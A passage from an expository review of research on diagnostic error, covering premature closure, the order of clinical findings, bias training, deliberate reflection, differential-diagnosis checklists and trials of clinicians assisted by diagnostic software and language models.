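Either way, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of cirrhosis, a probability of about 89%. If the vignette doesn't mention an operation, and the reader infers nothing from that, the odds are 400 to 1, a probability of 99.75%. Learning of the operation raises the probability of cancer from 0.25% to 11%, as Norman says it should.

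Order affects only what the reader believes before she has read all the findings. If she reads about the operation first, her odds fall to 1 to 1 before the examination raises them again, whereas if she reads about it last, they rise to 400 to 1 before falling. Even if the findings are related, a reader who accounts for the connection will reach the same answer in either order, because the share of patients with a disease who have both findings doesn't depend on which one she learns about first.

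Norman reports that he used AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis vignette and that the result confirmed his prediction, but he gives no figures.

His argument gives students a reason to take the wrong disease more seriously, but not to choose it. A reader with the beliefs above would still answer "cirrhosis", which she considers 89% likely, against 11% for the wrong disease. A rational reader could get the vignette wrong if the distracting finding made the wrong disease more probable than the right one. She would then have reasoned well but been unlucky with an unusual patient.

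She can also reason well from mistaken beliefs. Suppose she thinks cirrhosis is only 20 times as common as returning prostate cancer, and doesn't know that spider-shaped blood vessels and the other findings favour cirrhosis. After she reads about the operation, her odds of cirrhosis against cancer are 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 to 1, which gives cancer a probability of 71%. Nothing she reads later changes these odds, so she writes down cancer, and more reading would not have helped her. This version of Norman's reply is a form of the knowledge explanation.

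### Whether order matters

If students had weighed all the evidence by Bayes's theorem, they would have been equally accurate whether the distracting finding came early or late. Al Essa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two positions in accuracy (0.11 and 0.17) or in how often students gave the misleading diagnosis (0.33 and 0.30). Norman calls the effect of position small.

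However, the study was too small to rule out an effect. Treating the two accuracy averages as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.12 for the difference between them. By the same rough calculation, a study would need about 140 students for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed.

An earlier experiment did find a clear effect of order. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) gave 72 residents in Rotterdam six simple and six complex cases, with the distracting finding in the same three positions. On the complex cases, residents made the correct diagnosis 43% of the time without a distracting finding, 36% with one at the end and 18% with one at the beginning. The late finding didn't detectably reduce accuracy, but moving it to the beginning halved the rate of correct diagnoses. Mistaken beliefs about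 the diseases can't explain this on their own, because someone who applies Bayes's theorem reaches the same answer in either order, even if their beliefs are mistaken.

Residents may have been better protected against a late distraction because many of them had already recognised the right disease, while students more often had no good diagnosis to hold on to when the misleading detail arrived. This would explain why the detail's position mattered more for residents, but neither study recorded what participants were thinking halfway through a case.

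Residents also depart from Bayes's theorem in ways unrelated to stopping early. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, gave 55 Canadian residents four vignettes and asked how probable a particular disease was in each. In two of the vignettes, some residents saw extra findings that are typical of the disease but don't distinguish it from others. For example, obesity is typical of Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disease, but most people with obesity don't have it. The extra findings should not have raised the estimates, but they multiplied the odds residents gave the disease by 2.83 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 6.15).

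For the other two vignettes, residents first rated their agreement with an absurdly high or low figure for how common a disease was. The figure that favoured the disease in question roughly doubled the odds residents gave it, compared with the opposite figure. Residents had only 90 seconds per vignette, and some may have believed the typical findings distinguished the disease, but it is harder to see how an absurd figure could count as evidence about the patient.

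One could argue that the order of findings may affect even a rational reader's diagnosis if she is free to stop early. When other patients are waiting, it makes sense for her to stop reading once the remaining findings are unlikely to change her diagnosis. If a misleading finding comes first, she could reach that point before she reads the evidence against it.

This justifies hurrying only if the early finding leaves her almost sure of the diagnosis. In the example of the lawyer, reading about the operation first brings the odds that the cancer is back to 1 to 1. More information is most useful at those odds, so a rational reader should slow down. Al Essa and colleagues asked for a diagnosis only at the end of each case and did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from their results which students had good reason to hurry.

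### Longer reading and wrong answers

Other experiments cast more doubt on reading time as a measure of closure. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility* (2024), Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues tested 68 Dutch residents on six diseases and a week later gave them cases of the same diseases, half of them with an early distracting finding. Residents spent more time on the cases with a distracting finding and were less confident, as one would expect from a conflict between hypotheses. Those who better knew the findings that distinguish one disease from another gave the misleading diagnosis less often, but took no longer than the others.

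Participants may have spent some of the extra time reading the distracting finding, since the two versions of a case differed only in whether they included it. That would not explain the lower confidence. Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Error* (2014), a column about the experiment with 72 residents, states that distracting findings lengthened diagnosis there too. Residents may notice a conflict that students miss, or the instruction to hurry may explain the difference. Either way, a misleading early finding does not always make people read faster.

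People can also make more errors without spending less time. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, doctors scored 0.41 on vignettes about difficult patients and 0.51 on vignettes about neutral ones, although they spent about as long on both. They remembered slightly fewer clinical findings from the difficult vignettes and more of the patients' behaviour, which seems to have drawn their attention away from the findings.

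Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, used an eye-tracker to see what 19 residents looked at in 12 written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis that a colleague had supposedly suggested. The suggestions strongly influenced the residents, who were right in 57% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

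Residents who got a case wrong after a wrong suggestion looked at the evidence for the right disease for 3.9 seconds on average, about as long as residents who had received a correct suggestion, so they had not neglected it. Only the residents who overcame a wrong suggestion and found the right diagnosis looked at this evidence for longer, at 6.3 seconds. They also spent 86 seconds on the whole case, compared with about 70 for everyone else.

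Extra attention may have helped these residents correct the suggestion, or they may have looked longer because they already knew which findings mattered. Staal and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, since experts who read medical images also spend more time on the relevant areas. The result rests on only 22 successful corrections. Still, it fits poorly with a simple version of premature closure in which misled doctors fail to read the contrary evidence, because the misled residents did look at it.

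Doctors can also read a test quickly without losing accuracy. Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues, in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 52 Dutch cardiology residents 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain. Some saw the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) before the patient's history, and others saw it after. Residents who had already seen the history knew what to look for and spent 40 seconds on the recording, compared with 64 seconds for the others. The two groups' diagnoses were almost equally accurate, at 0.75 and 0.74.

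Tio and colleagues also found that residents who spent longer on the second part of a case improved their diagnosis more. This correlation may not mean that patience prevents errors, because it covers both groups together. Residents who began with the electrocardiogram had more room to improve, because their first diagnoses scored 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the other group. Their second part was also the history, which took longer to read than an electrocardiogram. These two differences could produce much of the correlation even if patience made no difference within either group.

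### Persistence and willingness to switch

The participants in all these experiments either had the whole case in front of them or received each part in turn. In a real consultation, a doctor who stops asking questions may never obtain the evidence against her first idea. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues came closer to this situation in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (2017). They gave four complex vignettes, in rounds, to each of 25 third-year medical students, 25 second-year residents and 25 faculty physicians. The first four rounds pointed towards a narrowing set of diagnoses, but the information from the fifth round on was inconsistent with the earlier rounds.

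Students, residents and faculty did not differ significantly in accuracy. At every level, participants tended to be more accurate if they kept more diagnoses on their list, asked for more rounds of information and changed their leading diagnosis when the evidence turned against it. Krupat and colleagues argue that because faculty know more than students, something other than knowledge must also affect whether people persist and stay open to alternatives.

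This is better evidence that stopping can cause errors than reading time is, because a participant who stops after the fourth round never receives the information that should change her mind. But the researchers did not control who persisted. Someone who recognises an inconsistent finding may ask for more information because she already suspects the right disease, in which case her knowledge explains both her persistence and her accuracy. Faculty may know more medicine in general without knowing more about the findings that distinguish these diseases. With 25 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate advantage for faculty.

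Changing one's mind also helped in the vignettes because the early information was misleading in all four. In the experiment by Eva and colleagues, where many physicians began with the right diagnosis, switching more often was a disadvantage. Krupat and colleagues show which habits go with success when the first impression is wrong, but a doctor with a real patient does not know whether hers is wrong.

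### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether stopping early causes errors, researchers would have to control when doctors can stop. Suppose that, a week before the main session, they ask residents how common the diseases in several pairs of similar diseases are, and how common various findings are in each disease. The researchers can then use Bayes's theorem to work out what each resident should conclude about a patient if she reasons soundly from her own estimates.

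In the main session, residents diagnose vignettes that contain the same findings in the same words, but the distracting finding comes early in some and late in others. Half the residents can give a diagnosis whenever they like. The others must first read every finding and answer a simple factual question about each one. Nobody tells either group to hurry or to trust their first impression. The three main explanations predict different results.

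| Source of the error | Early compared with late distracting finding | Effect of having to read everything | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too soon | More errors among residents who can stop | Removes most of the extra errors | Matches the resident's own estimates once she has read everything |
| Confirmation bias | More errors in both groups | Little change | Favours the first hypothesis more than her estimates justify |
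| Sound reasoning from mistaken beliefs | No difference among residents who read everything | Little change | Matches her estimates, which are wrong |

The factual questions ensure that residents read, but they might also encourage second thoughts, so some participants should be required to read everything without being asked questions while an eye-tracker records what they look at. A resident who reads everything may still have stopped considering alternatives, so researchers could ask a separate group to think aloud. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, did this with seven new residents during real emergency consultations, and identified when each resident proposed, tested and confirmed a hypothesis. When a resident last mentions an alternative fits the definition of premature closure better than how fast she reads, although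 talking may change how she reasons.

The results might well support more than one explanation. Suppose that residents who can stop reading early are right in 20% of cases when a distracting finding comes early and 36% when it comes late, and that requiring them to read the whole case raises the first figure to 28% and leaves the second unchanged. Stopping too soon would then account for half of the 16-point gap. Mistaken beliefs could not explain the other half, because a resident who read everything and reasoned soundly from those beliefs would reach the same answer in either order. That half would have to come from how residents interpreted or remembered the later findings once they had a first diagnosis in mind.

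## Can clinicians be trained to keep alternatives open?

If doctors sometimes know enough to find the right diagnosis but stop looking too soon, training might teach them to keep looking. Researchers have tried teaching clinicians about cognitive biases, telling them to slow down, and guiding them through a structured second look at the case. Only the structured second look has improved accuracy with any consistency, mainly on difficult written cases, and even that has failed in some experiments. Few studies have tested these methods with real patients.

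### Teaching about biases

Many courses on bias teach cognitive forcing strategies, which are rules that require a clinician to take a step she might otherwise skip, such as naming another possible diagnosis before she stops looking. If she has diagnosed heart failure in a breathless man, she has to ask what else could cause his breathlessness. The rule is the same for every patient, so in principle she can learn it once and use it for any disease.

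Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) taught cognitive forcing strategies to 145 final-year medical students at McMaster during an emergency medicine placement (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*). In a 90-minute seminar, the students learned about search satisficing and availability bias and practised countering them on cases. Another 46 students had the same 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups worked through six test cases in their end-of-placement exam.

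In two of the cases, a student could easily miss a second diagnosis after finding the first. One X-ray, for example, showed both a dislocated finger and a broken bone in the hand. Of the trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others. In another two cases, the correct diagnosis was a rarer disease than the obvious one, and 45% of each group found it.

The last two cases had only one diagnosis, to test whether the training made students find problems that weren't there. It did not seem to, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others still named a second diagnosis. Both groups were at least as willing to add a diagnosis when the patient had no second problem as when there was one. They had trouble telling which patients had a second problem, and a rule to keep looking doesn't help with that.

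The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers also assigned whole placements to the seminar or to private study, instead of assigning students at random. On the two cases that each had a single diagnosis, 76.5% of the trained students found it, compared with 55% of the others, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start.

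Some trials of bias training have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins that aimed to improve the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on vignettes designed to provoke those errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a study in which final-year students who had learned about biases outperformed a control group on five similar cases. Jenkins's training concerned a single disorder, so it may have improved participants' knowledge of that disorder as well as their general habits.

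Clinicians may also forget what a seminar taught them. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019) avoided this problem in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* by putting the reminders on the screen. The tool's prompts, which spell SLOW, ask clinicians whether they are sure, what might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They recruited doctors and students online and randomly assigned them to solve ten short cases with or without the tool. Participants averaged 2.8 correct answers with the tool and 3.1 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.94 to 0.45, so the tool is unlikely to have added even one correct answer across the ten cases.

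About three quarters of the people who started the trial gave incomplete or unusable answers, so those who finished may not be typical. The two groups took about equally long, so some participants may have clicked through the prompts without thinking. In separate interviews, however, doctors who tried the tool felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate. If the trial is right, their good opinion of the tool is weak evidence that it works.

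### Telling clinicians to slow down

In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues tested whether doctors make fewer errors when told to take their time, which would be the simplest remedy if haste were the cause. They asked some residents to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful residents took longer but were no more accurate. Monteiro and Norman had already concluded in *Diagnostic Reasoning* (2013) that slowing down, reducing distractions and paying conscious attention had no impact on error rates.

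Sherbino and colleagues mention a related study of doctors taking a Canadian licensing exam, in which quicker diagnoses tended to be more accurate. This does not mean that speed improves accuracy, because a doctor who recognises a disease answers quickly and is usually right, while a puzzled doctor takes longer and is more often wrong. Changing the instructions is a better test because it changes how long doctors take without changing what they know.

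An instruction to slow down also leaves the doctor to decide what to do with the extra time. The breathless man's doctor could spend five more minutes looking for reasons to believe he has heart failure. She might do better if she followed a procedure that included looking for reasons to doubt that diagnosis.

### Deliberate reflection on one case

Mamede and her colleagues developed a procedure of this kind called deliberate reflection. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* sets out its steps. The doctor gives an initial diagnosis, which for the breathless man is heart failure. She lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and any she would expect but has not found. Then she names plausible alternatives and makes the same lists for each. Before she has asked about the man's stools, her notes might look like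 this.

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Breathless on the stairs, swollen ankles | Sleeps flat | Prominent neck veins, crackling lungs |
| Narrowed airways | Breathless on the stairs | Normal breathing test | Decades of smoking |
| Anaemia | Breathless on the stairs, pale eyelids | Nothing clear | Nothing yet, but no blood count |

Finally, she ranks the diagnoses by how likely they are. Anaemia now comes first, so she orders a blood count and asks about bleeding. The last column is useful because people easily overlook what is missing. When the doctor listened to the man's lungs and heard nothing unusual, she may not have thought of that as evidence.

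Deliberate reflection does not supply medical knowledge, so *A layered analysis* recommends it only for cases where the learner already has enough knowledge to reflect on.

### Experiments with deliberate reflection

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008), 42 Brazilian residents diagnosed 16 cases, some by reflection and the rest by first impression. Reflection improved accuracy on the complex cases and made no difference on the simple ones.

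Two years later, a team led by Mamede tested whether reflection could correct availability bias in the Rotterdam experiment, where a recently seen case misled second-year residents but not first-year ones. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) reports that residents first diagnosed four potentially misleading cases quickly, then went back and reflected on the same four. The second-year residents' average score rose from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, close to the 2.19 they had scored on cases unlike any they had just seen. The first-year residents' average rose from 2.03 to 2.31.

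The researchers concluded that reflection tends to counter availability bias. But the first-year residents also improved, although the earlier cases had not misled them, so reflection may help with hard cases in general, or perhaps any second look would have helped. To test these explanations, the researchers would have needed one group to reconsider the cases without the procedure and another to reflect on cases that did not resemble earlier ones.

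An experiment with 61 Brazilian medical students had a better control. All the students gave an initial diagnosis for each of 12 images of skin conditions. One group then reflected while the other spent the time on an unrelated task, and everyone gave a final diagnosis. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that the students who reflected averaged 49.7% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for the others, a difference of one to two images out of 12. The passage of time alone can't explain this difference, but an informal second look at the images might.

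Reflection did not detectably change the students' confidence, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. This limits how much reflection could reduce premature closure, because clinicians presumably stop looking once they feel confident enough. A clinician who remains just as confident when she is wrong will still stop too soon unless someone makes her reflect.

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 186 Irish students to three groups, each of which diagnosed four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The other two followed the reflection procedure, one told to name two alternatives and the other six.

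| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the effect of reflection on final accuracy was somewhere between a loss of 13 percentage points and a gain of 2. Lambe and colleagues suggest that the students may have reasoned carefully even when asked for a first impression, which would have left little for reflection to add. The cases were also difficult but not complex, since none involved a second disease.

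The last column also shows that in more than a quarter of cases, students who reflected had the right disease on their list but chose a different one. They had kept alternatives open, as advocates recommend, but probably did not know which findings should decide between the diseases they had listed.

Reflection may also fail to become a habit. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a trial in which general practice residents who had learned the procedure later diagnosed new cases no better than residents who had not. In most of the successful experiments, researchers told participants to reflect on the case in front of them, which is easier than remembering to do so when busy.

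### Extra thought or extra data

The largest improvement came from Bass and colleagues' experiment with kidney cases, in which accuracy rose from 35% to 67% across specialists and residents. Participants based their first diagnoses only on the patient's complaint, age, sex and any risk factors, and the clinical setting. They then received the rest of the case, analysed it and gave a final diagnosis.

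The rise therefore reflects both analysis and learning more about the patient. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group working without a reasoning strategy. If such a group had reached 60% with the same extra data, analysis would explain only about 7 points of the rise.

Comparison with the Irish students suggests that the extra data was important. The specialists and residents changed about 53 of their 150 diagnoses, and all but about two of those changes replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one. The students, who received no new information, made 70 changes between a right and a wrong diagnosis, and 40 of those were from right to wrong. But the data can't explain the whole difference, because kidney doctors also know far more about kidney disease than students know about medicine in general.

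Bass and colleagues compared two methods of analysis, using the same data for everyone. One closely resembled deliberate reflection. In the other, participants drew a scheme for working out the cause of the complaint and used it to analyse the findings. Residents had about 5.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis when they used the scheme (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 20.3). Specialists did about equally well with both methods, but they didn't draw the scheme in 70% of the cases where they should have. The estimate for residents is very rough because there were only six of them, but it gives some reason to doubt that listing findings for and against a diagnosis is the best way to analyse every case.

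### Wrong changes, delays and extra tests

The value of reflection depends on how often the first diagnosis is right. In a hypothetical example, reflection corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of right ones. If a doctor is initially right in 40 of 100 difficult cases, she gains 12 correct diagnoses and loses two. If she is initially right in 90 of 100 routine cases, she gains two and loses four or five. Reflection can therefore do net harm in routine practice, even when it is four times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one.

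Reflection also takes time. Lambe and colleagues allowed up to 15 minutes per case, which is longer than many doctors have for a whole consultation. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong raised this objection in an editorial about the Rotterdam experiment. They argued that doctors have to use reflection selectively, but that nobody had shown how to recognise when a mental shortcut was becoming a harmful bias. This is a serious problem for any attempt to prevent premature closure, because misleading cases often look routine.

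A clinician who takes more alternatives seriously may also order more tests. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019), in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, asked emergency doctors and students in Malaysia to spend three months using a short set of questions, including "What if I am wrong? What else?" One doctor had planned to send home a patient who looked well but had unusual knee pain. The questions prompted the doctor to order an X-ray, which showed a bony growth. The study collected such stories in focus groups and did not measure accuracy. It also didn't count how many of the X-rays prompted by the questions showed nothing, so we can't tell whether the extra tests were worthwhile.

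### What the reviews conclude

In 2012, Graber and colleagues reviewed attempts to improve clinicians' thinking. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that the review covered 41 studies and found three approaches that worked: increasing clinicians' knowledge, improving their reasoning, and giving them support from other people or from tools. Norman cites the same review in his 2026 commentary to support his claim that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise specific biases reduces errors. Both readings could be right, because a course can improve clinical reasoning without teaching about bias.

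A meta-analysis in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (2019) found that reflection had an average benefit of 0.38 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores varied as much as they did among the Irish students, that would be about one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases. The review covered studies published up to 2016, so it does not include the Irish experiment, where such a large benefit is unlikely. In *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (2017), Mamede and Schmidt reviewed the literature and found that reflection helped most when specific instructions confronted physicians with evidence from the case. Studies of other forms of reflection had conflicting results.

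More recent reviewers still disagree about bias training. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, writes that the research is mixed but tends to show a benefit. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026) says that many current methods have limited to non-existent effects on accuracy and error. They may disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. Ginsburg considers various outcome measures, and a course can teach people the names of biases, or convince them that they reason better, without improving their diagnoses.

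Success on vignettes does not establish that patients benefit. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) notes that researchers have studied clinicians' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations, and calls for tests in real settings. Reflection could have a larger or smaller effect with real patients than it does on vignettes. Listing expected but absent findings might lead a doctor to ask a question that a vignette would already have answered. But a doctor in a clinic might not make the list, because she has other patients waiting and no researcher to remind her.

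### Which explanation the results favour

If premature closure is a general fault in reasoning, a general lesson about it should help with many diseases. Most of the better-controlled tests give little support to this prediction. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The Brazilian training on jaundice and diarrhoea took the second approach.

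The successes of deliberate reflection are harder to explain by lack of knowledge alone. A resident who corrects a diagnosis by rereading the same case must have had the relevant knowledge when she made the mistake. Monteiro and Norman can accept this, because they think strategies that help clinicians apply what they know have some success. But then they also accept part of the bias explanation, since its advocates have always said that clinicians fail to use their knowledge. The two sides then disagree only about whether a general reminder is enough to make clinicians use it.

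Advocates of the bias explanation reply that the training in these trials was too brief. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) regard overcoming bias as a skill, and few people learn a skill in 90 minutes. Kahneman, whom Norman quotes, warned that "little can be achieved without a considerable investment of effort". Sherbino and colleagues concede that repeated teaching might have done more, although their earlier pilot study found no effect even immediately after the session. They also suggest that because experienced doctors rely more on intuition than students do, they might benefit more.

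This reply is reasonable, but testing it would take a trial in which clinicians practise for months, receive feedback and then diagnose unfamiliar diseases. The reply also does not explain the result in Ireland, where students had the steps on paper in front of them and did not have to remember any training.

Another defence is that teachers have used the wrong remedy for the bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) argues that simple forcing strategies may be enough against anchoring, while confirmation bias often requires more demanding methods such as guided reflection. To choose between them, a teacher would have to know which bias a clinician was prone to. The physicians in the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues could not agree on that even when reading the same case.

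All these methods also depend on the clinician to think of the alternatives herself. When Lambe and colleagues asked students for six alternatives, the students gave about three on average, and their lists included the right diagnosis hardly more often than those of students asked for two.

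## Do alternatives supplied from outside help?

A doctor who never thinks of anaemia can't weigh it against heart failure, however carefully she reflects. If someone shows her a list that includes anaemia, she only has to recognise that it fits the patient, which is easier than recalling it. Researchers have supplied such lists on paper, through diagnostic software and, more recently, through language models. These aids often improve diagnosis in experiments, as long as the list includes the right disease, but it is much less clear that they help real patients.

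### Checklists of possible diagnoses

In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry suggested that clinicians use checklists of diseases to consider, as well as general checklists that prompt them to think carefully. A checklist for breathlessness might list anaemia alongside heart failure and narrowed airways.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of checklist with a general reminder. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness and could order up to 30 tests per patient. The reminder group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. Another group did the same with a checklist of 17 diseases, which included the right one for only three of each student's six patients. The researchers warned these students that the checklist might be incomplete.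 A control group gave only a final diagnosis.

| Help given | Final diagnosis correct | Right disease on the student's own list | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | No list required | 59 |
| Reminder to list alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 |
| Checklist without the right disease | 43% | 66% | 68 |
| Checklist with the right disease | 75% | 89% | 73 |

The reminder alone made little difference, but a checklist that contained the right disease raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. Many students apparently knew enough to recognise the disease but had not thought of it. Some of the gain may have come from guessing, since picking from 17 diseases is easier than recalling one. Even with the right disease on the checklist, students wrote it down for 89% of patients but chose it for only 75%. Lambe's students also often listed the right disease and then chose another.

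The checklist also made students more confident when it did not contain the right disease. Their accuracy was 6 points below the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their confidence was 9 points higher. A doctor with an incomplete checklist might therefore think she has considered everything and stop looking.

Whether a checklist is worth using depends partly on how often it includes the right disease. On the averages above, gains and losses would balance if it did so for only 19% of patients. But that figure is uncertain, because the confidence intervals, which allow for differences in case difficulty, also include a gain of only 11 points and a loss of 15. With those values, gains and losses would balance at 58%.

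Other studies of checklists have had mixed results. *Diagnostic Errors*, a 2022 study of surgical trainees, found no significant difference in errors between trainees who used differential diagnosis checklists and those who did not. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments by Sibbald and colleagues in which clinicians made fewer mistakes reading electrocardiograms and diagnosing heart valve disease when they checked their diagnoses against a checklist.

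### Lists before and after a first diagnosis

If a doctor's first hypotheses steer her search, a list of alternative diagnoses should help most if she sees it before she starts asking questions. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014) with 297 general practitioners in England. Each diagnosed nine simulated patients online, requesting information one item at a time. In every case, a disease more common than the correct one could explain some of the symptoms.

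One group of doctors read a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list averaged 17 diseases and always included the right one. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the diseases that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer. The control group saw no list. Doctors were right in 69% of cases with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with none. The improvement over no list was larger than chance would readily explain for the early list (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), but not for the late list.

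This does not establish that early lists work better than late ones, because the researchers compared each list only with having no list. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives the early list an advantage of 4 percentage points over the late one, with a range from −1 to 9. The late list was also tailored to each doctor's questions, so the two lists differed in content as well as timing.

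The early list had no detectable effect on how many questions doctors asked or how long they took. It may have led them to ask better questions or to interpret the same answers differently, but counting questions can't distinguish the two.

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, found that late help worked better than early help. They tested Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses when a user enters a patient's details and symptoms. In the study, 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians each worked through 16 written cases. Everyone first listed possible diagnoses from the complaint alone. Half then used Isabel before reading the rest of the case, and half used it afterwards. The final list contained the right disease in 25% of cases with early use and 30% with late use (95% confidence interval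 for the difference, 1 to 8 points).

Late users could enter findings from the whole case, which gave the program more information. Because everyone read the same complete case, early suggestions could not change which information participants obtained, as they could in the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues. The contrast between the two studies is therefore compatible with the idea that early hypotheses steer the search for information. But Sibbald's experiment did not test a list shown before any hypothesis, because even the early users had already written down their own ideas. The advantage of late use was also not predicted consistently. The article predicted that late use would improve accuracy, whereas the study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, predicted the greatest improvement from early use.

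Isabel's list of diseases helped students most, as one would expect if they had the most trouble recalling diseases on their own. After reading the whole case without Isabel, students in the late group had the right disease on their lists in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for practising physicians. With Isabel, the students reached 26% and the physicians 30%.

However, a program can only help if doctors use it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors sought and examined Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. Kostopoulou's team therefore built a tool that displays possible diagnoses as soon as the doctor types the patient's complaint into the medical record. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested it with 34 general practitioners. Each saw six actors playing patients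 without the tool and, on a later day, six others with it. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, with no significant increase in tests or consultation length.

Because the doctors always used the tool in their second session, practice could have contributed to this gain. The researchers dismissed that possibility because accuracy did not rise significantly within either session. But in the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each successive patient. This may have been chance, but if the trend had continued, the odds would have been 77% higher six patients later, more than the 41% increase the researchers attributed to the tool. Giving half the doctors the tool in their first session would have settled the question, though those doctors might then have remembered its lists in their second.

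### Physicians working with a language model

A language model can suggest diagnoses from a free description of the whole case, so it could supply better alternatives than a fixed checklist. But in an early trial by Goh and colleagues in 2024, physicians with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did only about as well as physicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than either group, so the physicians evidently didn't benefit from much of what it could have suggested.

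In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the clinician's top three diagnoses. Clinicians were right 37.2% of the time without the model and 57.5% with it, but GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

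Clinicians in the AI group gave their own diagnoses first, so the trial shows how they responded when the model contradicted them. In 178 answers, the clinician was initially wrong and the model was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these (48%), so seeing the right diagnosis was often not enough to correct the error. The trial did not measure what clinicians knew, so it can't show whether the remaining errors were due to bias or a lack of knowledge.

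The AI group's initial accuracy was 25.4%, compared with 37.2% in the control group. Clinicians who knew that suggestions were coming may have put less effort into their first answers. If so, the 32-point rise within the AI group overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate.

Other recent trials have also found benefits. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for clinicians to work with an AI system. Qazi and colleagues (2026) began their trial by teaching physicians in a lower-middle-income country how to use AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (March 2026) reports a trial with 68 students. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family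 physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, displayed suggestions during some of them.

| Trial | Accuracy without a language model | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning* | 32.4% | 77.5% |
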